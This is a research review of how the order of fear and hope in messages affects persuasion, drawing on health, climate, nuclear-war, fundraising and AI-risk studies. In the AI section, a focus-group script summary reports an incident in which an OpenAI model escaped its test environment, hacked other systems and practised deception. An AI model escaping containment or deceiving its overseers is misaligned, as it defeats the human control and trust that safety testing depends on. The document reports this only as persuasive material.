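Besides transportation, arousal may be another route from an emotional shift to persuasion. *Go With The Flow* (Noland, 2025) tested a public service announcement about melanoma, a skin cancer, that moved from humour to sadness to hope. Other viewers saw a version that stopped after the sad part or one that ended on a neutral part. The version that ended on hope aroused people more than either of the others. Noland's analysis linked this arousal to how engaged people were with the message and how great they thought the risk was.

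The neutral ending helps show that the extra arousal came from hope and not just from having a third part. But every version opened with humour and then turned sad, so the experiment can't show whether hope works better at the end than at the beginning. The result for pleasure is weaker than the one for arousal. People felt more pleasure after the hopeful ending than after the version that stopped at sadness, but Noland reports no such advantage over the neutral ending.

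Arousal doesn't always help a message. Lee, Martinez and Bolls (2026), in *Emotional Flow in Vaccine Communication*, showed 86 students at an American university four videos that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination and other precautions. Each video lasted about two and a half minutes and showed the same young man reading a script to the camera. Two were positive throughout, combining hope with gain framing, and told students that precautions would bring back concerts, sports and time with friends. The other two combined hope with loss framing and told students what they would miss without precautions. Every student saw all four in random order while sensors recorded heart rate, skin conductance and activity in the frown muscle.

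During the videos with a shift, students' hearts slowed more, which suggests closer attention. Their arousal was higher and they frowned more. When they rated the videos afterwards on seven-point scales, though, the videos with a shift did worse on every measure:

| Rating after the video | Videos with a shift | Positive throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Hope | 4.30 | 5.12 |
| Scepticism | 2.82 | 2.15 |
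| Support for the university's vaccine requirement | 5.63 | 5.85 |

The difference in hope is about half a standard deviation. The difference in support is only about an eighth, and support stayed high in both cases. (The methods section gives the scepticism score for the videos with a shift as 4.29, which seems to be an error, since it is the hope score given there for the same videos.)

Lee and colleagues had expected a shift to reduce scepticism. Nabi and Green thought emotional change would make it harder for people to argue with a message, but these students may have used their extra attention to argue with it. Lee and colleagues suggest that the change of tone made the video's attempt to persuade more obvious, and that students may have resented pressure to accept a requirement. Skurka and his colleagues suspected something similar of their nature films, but neither team tested its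 explanation.

Extra attention does not always make people suspicious. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which videos that moved from negative to positive also slowed viewers' hearts, but made them more willing to help others. A slowing heart can show that people are paying attention to a message, but not whether they agree with it.

The experiment offers little evidence on whether a warning should move from fear to hope. Its unpleasant material was about missing concerts, not illness or death. It is also unclear which mood came first, because the captions describe a move from negative to positive, but according to the discussion all the videos began in a similar tone. Since no video was unpleasant throughout, the frowning and the lower hope may simply be reactions to unpleasant content.

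Students' heart rates and frowns also differed between the two kinds of video throughout the message, even before the shift. Lee and colleagues think the presenter's voice and face may have differed slightly from the start. If so, the physiological measures don't isolate the moment when the mood changes, which is the main reason for using them. Equipment failures also left small samples of 77 students for heart rate and 53 for the frown muscle.

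### Longer messages and untested links

One recurring fault in this research is that messages with a shift are often longer or say more than the messages they are compared with. Alam's stories and Peinado's videos both had this problem. A longer message gives people more time to become absorbed, and one with two halves gives them more facts. Lee and colleagues matched the length of their videos, but the content still differed, since some parts told students what they would lose and others what they would regain.

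The other fault is that researchers usually assign messages at random but only measure the feeling or absorption that is supposed to persuade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a longer story raises transportation (absorption in the story) by 0.4 standard deviations. Suppose also that people who already care about the subject are both more absorbed and more inclined to agree, so that each standard deviation of transportation goes with 0.25 more agreement, even though absorption persuades nobody. A standard mediation analysis would multiply the two numbers and report that the story increased agreement by 0.10 through transportation, when the true increase was zero.

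One warning sign is an indirect effect without an overall one. In the example, the analysis would also find a direct effect of −0.10, which cancels out the indirect effect. In a small experiment the direct effect would probably not be significant, so a researcher might ignore it and report only the indirect one. Studies in this field often find an indirect effect without an overall one. In the experiment about the farmer, good reviews had no significant overall effect on readers' attitudes or their willingness to share the article, but Winkler and colleagues found significant indirect effects through transportation. Peinado's videos and the film about stress at work gave the same combination.

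The indirect effects may still be real. A message can persuade in one way and put people off in another, as the vaccination videos may have done. But researchers can't tell from a mediation analysis whether an indirect effect is real unless they also manipulate the mediator.

### An experiment that would avoid both faults

A better experiment could use the four versions of the house-fire message, keeping the facts and length the same and changing only the tone. Researchers would ask about people's beliefs weeks beforehand, as Schmidt and colleagues did. Afterwards they would check that people had learned the same facts and had equal confidence in the remedy, since advice given in a grim tone may make a smoke alarm sound less useful.

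They would also vary transportation at random, for example by having half the viewers of each version first read a review that calls the film dull and clumsy. The review would have to criticise the storytelling without casting doubt on the facts, as Winkler and colleagues were careful to do. If shifts persuade by absorbing people, their advantage should shrink among viewers who read the review. If it stays the same, something else is responsible.

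A review would not test the other main claim, that the ending emotion persuades. Researchers could test it by giving some viewers a dull puzzle for ten minutes before asking what they intend to do. Hope or fear left over from the film should fade in that time, while beliefs about alarms should mostly last. If an advantage disappeared after the puzzle, it probably depended on the feeling.

Some viewers would use a slider, and others would answer questions about hope, relief and fear at several points. A separate group would only watch the film, so researchers could check whether measuring feelings had changed the result. The outcomes should include perceived risk and efficacy, the two judgements in the EPPM. Adams and colleagues looked at both in their 2022 test of a story from Know the Truth, a youth campaign about opioids.

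Such an experiment would need far more people than any in this area has had. If shifts had an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations and a bad review removed it completely, the experiment would need about 3,100 people to detect this with 80% power, nine times as many as Alam recruited. If the review only halved the advantage, the experiment would need about 12,500.

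## Whether people act after the message is over

Most experiments on fear and hope end with a questionnaire, so they don't measure what people do later. A man who has just watched a film about house fires may sincerely say he will fit a smoke alarm, but by the weekend the feeling may have gone and he may still not have bought one. Peinado, unusually, checked on drivers a week after showing them videos about texting at the wheel.

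Research on climate films, nuclear war talks, climate messages and online fundraising provides more evidence about later action. Very little of it varied the order of emotions, so even strong evidence about action may not show whether order matters.

### Two climate films

In *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), former US vice-president Al Gore gives a slide lecture on climate change. Howell (2014), in *Using the transtheoretical model of behavioural change to understand the processes*, notes that almost the whole film is about the problem. Near the end, Gore mentions remedies such as renewable energy and reminds the audience of past successes, including the civil rights movement. He finishes by asking what future generations will think of parents who failed to wake up in time, and the credits list things to do, such as writing to Congress. The film is therefore a long warning followed by a short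 hopeful part and a reproach.

Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, studied a group of moviegoers and a group of students. Taken together, the two studies found that the film increased viewers' knowledge, concern and willingness to cut their emissions. But according to The Conversation, a follow-up a month later found that this willingness did not necessarily lead to action. The moviegoers had come to a free showing organised by a campaign group, and many already believed in climate change and wanted to do something about it.

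*The Al Gore effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) measured action through records of carbon offset purchases rather than by asking people what they had done. Carbon offsets are payments to projects that cut or absorb emissions to make up for the buyer's own. In the two months after the release of *An Inconvenient Truth*, purchases rose by 50% in areas within 10 miles of a showing, relative to areas further away. To illustrate with invented numbers, if purchases rose from 100 to 110 in the distant areas and from 100 to 165 in the nearby ones, the relative increase would be 50%, because 165 ÷ 110 = 1.5.

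The film probably caused much of the increase in offset purchases. Cinemas don't choose films at random, and a town that shows a climate documentary may have more people who would buy offsets anyway, but areas that showed the film and areas that didn't had similar buying patterns at other times. Jacobsen found little evidence that those buyers bought offsets again a year later.

*The Age of Stupid* (2009) is bleaker. An old man living alone in 2055 watches footage from 2008 and asks why people didn't save themselves when they could. The opening shows the Sydney Opera House in flames and London under water, so the disaster has already happened and the story can't end in a rescue. Some of the people in the footage grow vegetables or decide not to fly, but the film doesn't tell viewers what to do. At many early screenings, staff handed out a short list of suggestions.

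Rachel Howell questioned 241 people at an Edinburgh cinema just before and just after they saw the climate change film *The Age of Stupid*, and 162 of them again 10 to 14 weeks later (Howell 2011, *Lights, camera … action?*). The table gives the percentage who agreed with three statements.

| Statement | Before | Just after | 10–14 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| I feel motivated to try to do something | 90.2 | 95.8 | 91.4 |
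| I can do something to stop it getting worse | 85.7 | 93.6 | 87.8 |
| I do as much as I can | 64.5 | 52.8 | 57.7 |

A film with no happy ending and few instructions made people feel more able to act, contrary to what one would expect from the EPPM. Howell thinks this is because most of them already knew how to cut their emissions. In a British experiment she cites, people who watched clips of *An Inconvenient Truth* also felt more able to help, even when the clips weren't positive.

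About one viewer in nine left *The Age of Stupid* depressed or doubtful that anyone could do enough. At the follow-up, the viewers who had found its message depressing reported taking about as much action as everyone else. This is some evidence that feeling gloomy at the end of a message doesn't stop committed people from acting, although only 26 people in the original sample had given such an answer.

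At that follow-up, Howell asked whether the film had prompted any of 20 actions, such as turning down the heating or writing to a politician. On average, people credited the film with 1.9 of them, and 40% credited it with none. Those who had been doing least before the film changed most. The most common change was trying to raise awareness among people they knew, which 45 people said they were doing, or doing more, because of the film. The next most common was deciding to cut down on holiday flights in the long term, which 35 people credited to the film.

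*Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications on individuals' attitudes* (Howell, 2014) reports what 104 of the viewers said about 15 months after the film. Their extra motivation and sense of being able to help had gone. Because of the film, 20 of them had planned to take their 2009 holidays without flying. Nine of the 20 flew, compared with the 10 Howell would have expected if the plans had made no difference.

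Only 20 people made a plan not to fly after seeing the film, so the true share who kept to it could be anywhere from about 30% to about 75%, and the film may still have prevented some flights. But people who had planned not to fly for other reasons were significantly more likely to avoid flying than people without such a plan. A long-held commitment or a shortage of money seems to have predicted behaviour better than a resolution made after a film.

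Howell also came to doubt the reasons people gave for their actions. At 15 months, many viewers credited the film with things, such as drying clothes on a rack, that they had earlier said they were doing for other reasons. They may have misremembered, or the earlier questionnaire may have prompted them to do more.

Howell also had no comparison group. Belief that lobbying politicians was worthwhile fell from 89% before the film to 83% at the first follow-up. She suspects that the scandal over British MPs' expenses, which broke in between, caused the drop. A group who hadn't seen the film would have shown whether she was right.

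### Why comparing films can't isolate the ending

People bought more carbon offsets after Gore's film, which included a call to action, but *The Age of Stupid*, which showed a hopeless future, failed to keep people off planes. Hope and hopelessness may not explain the difference, because the two studies measured different behaviors in different ways. Buying an offset takes a few minutes and some money, while giving up flying may mean giving up a holiday. Jacobsen counted purchases in the two months after release, and Howell relied on what people remembered more than a year later. Gore's film might have done just as badly if somebody had asked its viewers about their flights.

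The audiences differed too. Nearly 78% of Howell's viewers had come partly because climate change interested or worried them, and 62% had given money in the past year to a group that campaigned on it. In one British study of *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a Hollywood disaster film about a sudden ice age, only 5% had come because they were interested in climate change or environmental films.

That film ends happily for its main characters. A climate scientist walks through the storm to find his son, a helicopter takes the survivors to safety, and the politician who had ignored the scientist's warnings admits he was wrong. British viewers were more concerned about climate change afterwards, but a later follow-up found that the concern hadn't lasted and that people didn't know what to do. They also thought it less likely that climate change would affect them in their lifetimes.

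An ending in relief might do this, because the audience sees the danger pass. But Howell blames the film's lack of realism. Ice covers much of North America within days, and viewers who find this absurd may lower their estimate of the real danger however the story ends.

To isolate the effect of the ending, a distributor would have to make two cuts of one film, identical until the last ten minutes, and assign them to towns at random. Researchers could then compare offset purchases near the cinemas, as Jacobsen did. None of the studies of these films compared two endings in this way.

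### Numb audiences and the threat of nuclear war

In the early 1980s, the Australian paediatrician Helen Caldicott toured the United States describing what one small nuclear warhead would do to the town where she was speaking. Thousands of activists traced their involvement to a Caldicott speech, and hundreds gave versions of it themselves. Insiders called the speech a "bombing run". By 1984, the director of Physicians for Social Responsibility, the group Caldicott had revived, thought the speech's time had passed. Someone had interrupted one evening to say that the audience knew all that and to ask what they could do.

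In *Scared stiff – or scared into action* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986), Peter Sandman, an expert on risk communication, and JoAnn Valenti argued that most Americans who did nothing about nuclear weapons were numb, not apathetic. Polls showed that they knew how serious the threat was, but they didn't seem terrified, because living with constant fear of nuclear war would be intolerable and they had learned not to feel it. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called this "psychic numbing".

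If that is right, more fear makes matters worse. Sandman and Valenti compared the situation to a house fire. Graphic images of fires may persuade people to buy smoke alarms, but they don't help someone whose house is already burning, and if he is denying the fire, they may deepen his denial.

This is close to the fear control that Witte described six years later. It also helps explain why activists overestimated the speeches. The people who praised the speeches had mostly not been numb to begin with, and their activism kept their fear manageable. Sandman and Valenti guessed that the speeches gave the committed new energy and caught the attention of the apathetic, but made numb people more numb.

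They proposed four remedies:

- Anger at the people responsible for the arms race, which turns attention outwards.
- Love for particular people and places, which gives people something to fight for.
- Hope, by which they meant a believable solution and a picture of a world without nuclear weapons, as well as a feeling.
- Action, starting with something small.

Hope had to have a real basis. The campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals attracted millions of people in 1982 because it seemed achievable. By 1985 many of them no longer believed in it, and some had stopped doing anything.

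People who collect signatures know that passers-by are more likely to read a leaflet after signing a petition than before, because it then helps them justify what they have just done instead of being a nuisance. Sandman and Valenti therefore wanted the first step to come early, with information following, whereas the usual fear appeal puts the request last. They also wanted that step to be easy, public and visibly useful.

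The essay makes an argument but does not test it. It acknowledges that researchers had hardly studied very frightened audiences, partly because terrifying people would be unethical. It cites a 1983 survey in which activists thought nuclear war more likely than other people did and worried about it more, but were also more convinced that citizens could prevent it. Worry and hope evidently went together in people who acted, but their activism may have produced both.

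Howell's results neither confirm nor refute Sandman and Valenti's view. Her depressed viewers kept acting, but they were already committed, and Sandman and Valenti expected frightening material to energise committed people.

### Sharing a warning and working for it

A much larger experiment has since compared easy and effortful responses to gloomy messages. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message that described the consequences of climate change to arouse negative emotions.

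The researchers asked participants whether they would share climate information on social media. Participants could also search pages of numbers for those that fitted a rule, and each completed page paid for a real tree. The task is deliberately dull so that the number of pages a person completes shows how much effort they will put in.

The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other intervention, but it reduced tree planting. Several other interventions also reduced tree planting, and none of the 11 increased it. The effects were mostly small and largely limited to people who weren't sceptical about climate change.

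A campaigner who measured only shares would have ranked the gloomy message first. It is less clear why the message reduced effort. People may have felt that the situation was hopeless, which would fit the EPPM, or the message may have left them with less patience for a tedious task. Other interventions also reduced tree planting, and most of them weren't gloomy, which slightly favours the second explanation.

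Random assignment makes this good evidence that a warning without hope can affect sharing and effort in opposite ways. It doesn't show what order to put fear and hope in, because no version of the gloomy message turned to hope. The study also measured only willingness to share, whereas people's effort led to real trees being planted.

### Giving money to a stranger

Medical fundraising records show how much people gave. *Building Persuasive Stories with Emotion Sequences*, a working paper by Knight, Liu and Kornish (2025), analysed 14,114 appeals of 100 to 250 words on the crowdfunding website GoFundMe. They split each appeal in half and used a language model to label each half as expressing sadness, fear, caring or no particular emotion. They then estimated how each sequence related to the share of its target that an appeal had raised, controlling for the size of the target, the length of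 the text, the appeal's age and how pleasant its wording was.

These figures are correlations. Someone who has good reason to expect an appeal to fail may end it fearfully, in which case the fear would accompany the poor result without causing it. To test for a causal effect, Knight and colleagues took 40 appeals, ten for each of four sequences, and had ordinary people use ChatGPT to help rewrite them, adding the emotions but keeping the facts. Other people saw the original and rewritten versions and rated how likely they would be to donate, from 1 to 10.

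| Sequence | Share of target raised on GoFundMe | Change in stated likelihood of donating after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness, then caring | 23% higher | +0.50 |
| Caring throughout | 14% higher | +0.32 |
| Sadness, then neutral | 15% higher | −0.01 |
| Neutral, then fear | 65% lower | +0.33 |

Only the sequences that ended on caring did well in both tests. Appeals on the website that ended on fear raised much less money, but the rewritten appeals that ended on fear did better than the originals. The 65% figure is based on very few cases, since only about 0.2% of all appeals expressed fear in their second half. Rewriting alone didn't explain the gains, because appeals that people rewrote with ChatGPT's help but without instructions about emotion did no better than the originals.

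Appeals rewritten to move from sadness to caring did better than the originals, which were neutral in both halves. Nobody rewrote an appeal to move from caring to sadness, so the experiment doesn't show whether putting the negative emotion first helped.

Some appeals in the website data moved from caring to sadness, and they raised about 4% less than appeals without that sequence, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between this order and the reverse looks large, but a gap of this size would turn up about one time in eight if order made no difference, because the estimate for caring followed by sadness is so imprecise. The general pleasantness of the wording also mattered, almost equally in the two halves of the appeal. These results give little support to saving the pleasant part of a message for the end, though expressions of caring did seem to help more there.

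Saying you are willing to donate is also not the same as donating. Knight and colleagues checked their questions on 50 real appeals and found that each extra point of willingness was associated with about 7% more of the target raised. At that rate, the half-point gain from sadness followed by caring would raise only about 4% more money, far less than the 23% on the website. The 7% is probably too low because single ratings are noisy, but the website figure may also include advantages unrelated to the writing.

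Their follow-up study of 396 people suggested that the sequence worked by making readers identify with the patient. Absorption in the story, which Nabi and Green emphasised, explained almost none of the gain. The researchers measured identification without manipulating it, so people already inclined to give may have identified more with the patient.

They also think the advantage of sadness followed by caring is probably specific to medical fundraising. A warning is meant to get readers to protect themselves, whereas these appeals are meant to get them to help somebody else. Every appeal also offers the same remedy on the page, so a reader left frightened for a stranger can donate immediately. That may be why a fearful ending did no harm in the experiment.

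### Easy acts and effortful ones

Talking to other people is the action most clearly linked to how a message ends. In Peinado's experiment, viewers whose video ended on the crash were more likely to talk about it in the following week than those whose video ended safely. The climate experiment didn't vary the ending, but its results are consistent with this, since gloom made people more willing to share. Both results suggest leaving people uneasy if the aim is to get them to pass the message on.

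Donations may follow the opposite pattern, with messages that end warmly raising more money. But the evidence comes from appeals to help sick strangers, and no one has tested this on donations to prevent a disaster.

There is no good evidence that the ending emotion affects harder or longer-lasting behaviour. The difference in people's plans not to fly was little more than chance would produce, and the video drivers saw affected their later texting only weakly, through a chain of other measures. Delay can't be the whole reason, because people in the climate experiment could start planting trees immediately and the gloomy message still reduced their effort.

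Howell recommends asking people to make a public pledge or a specific plan in the minutes after a film, while they are still concerned. After a film about house fires, for example, organisers could sell smoke alarms in the foyer and ask buyers to write down which evening they will fit them. Buyers would still have to fit the alarms, but they would not have to remember to buy them a week later, when their mood had changed.

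## Tests of warnings and hopeful messages about AI catastrophe

People who warn of an AI catastrophe mostly want regulation, a pause in development or an international agreement. Nobody in the audience can bring those about alone, whereas someone warned about house fires can buy a smoke alarm.

A few researchers and campaign groups have tested warnings about AI catastrophe on the public. None of them seems to have published a comparison of the same message with fear first and with hope first, so there is no direct evidence on which order works better. But one experiment compared fear, hope, and fear followed by hope, and other tests show which dangers people find believable and which they say would move them to act.

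### Fearful, hopeful and mixed articles

Johanna Roniger ran that experiment in 2023 or 2024 for a master's degree at the University of Oxford. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. Public awareness of AI has changed a great deal since, so her averages are out of date, though the differences between the articles' effects may still hold.

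All three articles explained that AI is advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, because somebody misuses them or because they get out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks. The hopeful one took a more optimistic view and described promising efforts to reduce them. The mixed article combined the two, moving from fear to hope, and no article used the reverse order.

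Afterwards, people rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). They said whether they would support a six-month pause on some AI development and a federal agency for AI like the one that approves drugs. They also said whether they expected to read or talk about the risks in the next six months.

| Outcome | Effect of the articles | What went with a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Fear raised it most, then mixed, then hope | Feeling afraid, finding the article credible |
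| Support for a federal agency | All three raised it, with no significant difference among them | Feeling afraid, finding the article credible, believing regulation works |
| Support for a pause | Fear had the strongest effect | Feeling afraid; feeling hopeful lowered support |
| Plans to read or talk about the risks | Fear and hope each raised them slightly | Feeling afraid or hopeful |

The fearful article cut the share of people who chose the lowest risk rating to a third of the control group's, and raised the share who chose the highest from 2% to 9%. Readers found it less credible than the other articles, which worked against the effect of the fear, so it might have had a larger effect if they had trusted it as much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fear added 0.6 points to the average rating and the loss of credibility took away 0.2. The article would then have raised the rating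 by 0.4, while an equally frightening article that kept readers' trust would have raised it by 0.6.

Readers of the hopeful article showed the highest average support for a federal agency, but hopeful feelings don't seem to have been the reason. These readers found the article more credible and had more faith that regulation would work (response efficacy). Fear was also associated with more support. On this outcome, Roniger's results fit the view that content matters more than mood.

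Hope even reduced support for a pause, possibly because the article offered hope about work already under way. A reader who thinks others are making progress on safety has less reason to want AI companies to stop, just as Hornsey and Fielding's readers felt less motivated to cut emissions after reading good news about emissions. A hopeful passage about what a pause could achieve might have had the opposite effect, but Roniger didn't test one.

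The mixed article is the only one of the three with a clear shift from fear to hope, and it didn't stand out on any outcome. Nabi and Green's theory predicts that people will read and talk more after an emotional shift, but Roniger reports significantly stronger plans to read and talk only for the fearful and hopeful articles. The mixed article also left people less worried than the fearful one. The hopeful ending may have calmed them, or the article may have covered the risks in less detail to make room for the remedies.

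With about 300 people per group, the experiment had roughly a 69% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two articles, and a 23% chance of detecting one of 0.1. It could therefore easily have missed a modest difference in support for regulation. Roniger asks readers to treat her results with caution, because she tested many things without firm hypotheses and struggled to choose the right statistical analysis. The experiment also used only one article of each kind, so something other than emotion may have made one more persuasive.

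### A script that builds from present harms to future ones

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a complete sequence for messages about AI risk. Engagious tests and refines messages for businesses and issue campaigns, according to its *Swing Voter Project* page. It held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July 2026, and again on 13 and 20 August.

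Participants turned dials while they listened to a script, much as Rossiter and Thornton's viewers did while watching the anti-speeding advertisements. Engagious hasn't said how many people took part, who paid for the research or what the dials recorded. Focus groups are usually small, and a client with a stake in the results may have commissioned these, so the findings are better for generating ideas than for settling disputes.

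The script that Engagious recommends has four parts:

1. Current problems, such as job losses, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and the loss of privacy.
2. An emerging problem, the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and practised deception.
3. Future problems, in which people use AI to cause catastrophic harm or to control others, or AI itself threatens humanity.
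4. Government action. The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, and companies would have to report worrying incidents and have a "kill switch" for a crisis. The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips, states could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centres.

This is a standard fear appeal with a longer buildup, in which the threat grows through the first three parts and the remedy comes last. It ends on hope only for listeners who believe the government can carry out the remedy. It also gives listeners nothing to do, unlike Peinado's videos, which told drivers to pull over.

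Engagious expected from the start that a script should win people's trust with present concerns before introducing catastrophe. The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to take catastrophe seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August, the full extent of the Hugging Face incident was known, and the new script told that story instead. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a sizable persuasive effect because it gave a real case to people who had dismissed the future problems as scaremongering.

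This doesn't show that the order of the script matters, because Engagious describes no version that put catastrophe first. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the incident, because the August script differed in other ways. That script acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly in July, with the more successful claim that AI is dehumanising.

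Still, a real case plausibly helped. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports another experiment, in which stories about AI harming identifiable people raised readers' concern more than statistical ones did, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Nobody can name the victims of an extinction that hasn't happened, so campaigners have to make that risk vivid in some other way.

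In July, participants supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Under the EPPM, people who see no threat should have no reason to respond, but job losses and harm to children may have been enough of a threat. A campaign for only these six policies might therefore leave out the third part of the script. A campaign would need that part to win support for a measure that makes little sense without the danger of catastrophe, such as a halt to the most advanced systems.

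Participants' objections were mostly about whether the remedy would work. Some conservative men feared that the United States would restrict itself while China remained unrestricted, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. Conservatives in general accepted government action reluctantly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or officials to enforce them badly. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. Explaining who would inspect the companies might have answered her, which more cheerful music over the fourth part would not have done.

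Engagious also tested a pro-AI script, which promised that AI would transform health, food production and the economy. Many participants didn't believe it. This isn't evidence against hopeful endings, because hope that AI will cure diseases is different from hope that people can prevent a catastrophe.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent about 35 minutes drawing out Soares's arguments and raising objections to them. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

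In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked audience members how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies develop it largely unimpeded. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 129 answered before the event and 113 after it. Kestin and Soares could match 89 who did both. The median estimate among these 89 rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints.

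That makes the change sound larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only stay where it was or jump to another range. The average rose by much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer as before. Those who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Heard about the risk before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
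|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

There was no control group that answered the same questions an hour apart without hearing about AI in between. This matters less here than in Howell's study of *The Age of Stupid*, because little can have happened outside the hall in an hour. The split of 29 increases to 6 decreases is also too lopsided to be due to chance, so something about the evening raised people's estimates.

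The result may be due to Soares's arguments or to how he dealt with the objections. People may also have given answers that suited the occasion, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, though the answers were anonymous. The pattern among newcomers doesn't show which explanation is right, because newcomers have more to learn and are also more likely to go along with the rest of the audience.

Forty people answered before the event but can't be matched to an answer given afterwards. If none of them changed their minds, the share who raised their estimate falls from 33% to about 22%.

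The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it began, 93% of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of American voters with the same wording, 70% agreed. AI researchers who answered a very similar question about the probability of extinction that year gave a median of 5%. The Harvard figure of 70% therefore does not show what the public or experts believe. The public's response to the same talk is harder to predict. Most people know less about the subject than this audience did and might be easier to influence, but the newcomers at Harvard were curious enough to spend an evening there.

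Kestin and Soares's survey is a limited test of emotional flow because they didn't ask what people felt or intended to do, and everyone heard the warning before the objections.

Earlier tests used a similar design. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* surveyed Americans and Dutch people before and after giving them news articles or videos about human extinction, also without a control group. In a pilot experiment described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of people said they were more concerned after spending an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Asking people whether a message has made them more concerned is close to a leading question.

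### Extinction compared with nearer harms

The Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety, studied which danger messages should focus on. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

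Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was most and which was least likely to make the person act, for example by signing a petition. Each message came up about 3,500 times. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and were the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups.

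This method ranks messages but doesn't show how well any of them works. If everybody found the jobs messages very slightly more persuasive than the extinction ones, the jobs messages would win every comparison between the two. A theme's rank depends on which others it is tested against, so a persuasive theme can come last and an unpersuasive one first. Weapons of mass destruction are also a possible cause of AI catastrophe, so the test doesn't show that messages about every kind of catastrophe fail to persuade people.

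Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by saying that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers outside their own experience, though they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for this in the case of AI. If people turn away from extinction because it terrifies them, a warning needs to show them more of what they can do about it and perhaps frighten them less. If they dismiss it because it seems unreal, the warning needs to make the threat more believable, and reassurance wouldn't help. The Engagious groups better fit the idea that extinction seems unreal, because a frightening real case made people there more persuadable, but those groups were listening to a script with a researcher present and couldn't easily turn away.

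A British trial produced a similar ranking. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, wanted to know why so many people worry about AI but so few campaign about it, according to its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the Lab ran a randomised trial in March 2026 in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation.

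The trial also measured emotions, and anger was the only one that predicted action, which complicates a debate about fear and hope. A message that ends on anger at a company may leave people readier to act than one that ends on fear, even though the ending is unpleasant. Sandman and Valenti had put anger at the people responsible first among their remedies for numbness about nuclear war. But as with hope in the skin-cancer data, people who were already inclined to sign may simply have been angrier. Angry people can also act against the wrong target.

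Talking about extinction doesn't seem to crowd out other concerns. Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. According to the University of Zurich, some people saw headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk and others saw headlines about present threats. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms. A script could therefore probably include both without one distracting from the other, but because people saw the headlines separately, the experiments can't show which should come first.

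People are also poor judges of what will move them, which weakens any ranking based on their predictions. Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Tell don't ask*, worked with the campaign group Extinction Rebellion to test climate advertisements on more than 350,000 Facebook users. In LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, Shreedhar says people had asked for gentle, polite messages, but the opposite did better in the trial. The most successful advertisements combined an urgent instruction with pictures of climate damage. If the same is true of AI, extinction messages could do better or worse in use than in Seismic's test.

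Opinions and actions can even move in opposite directions. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) gave 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy competing political arguments about AI's effect on the economy, and offered them real petitions on Change.org. The arguments shifted people's policy preferences but made them less likely to mobilise. Roniger's measures of support for regulation and a pause may predict her readers' actions just as poorly.

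### How far the health findings transfer

Most of the evidence on fear and hope comes from research on health. A vaccine is a proven remedy that one person can get in an afternoon, and it protects that person even if nobody else gets it. The remedy for AI catastrophe, by contrast, is a law or treaty that thousands of people must demand together, and nobody knows for certain that it would work.

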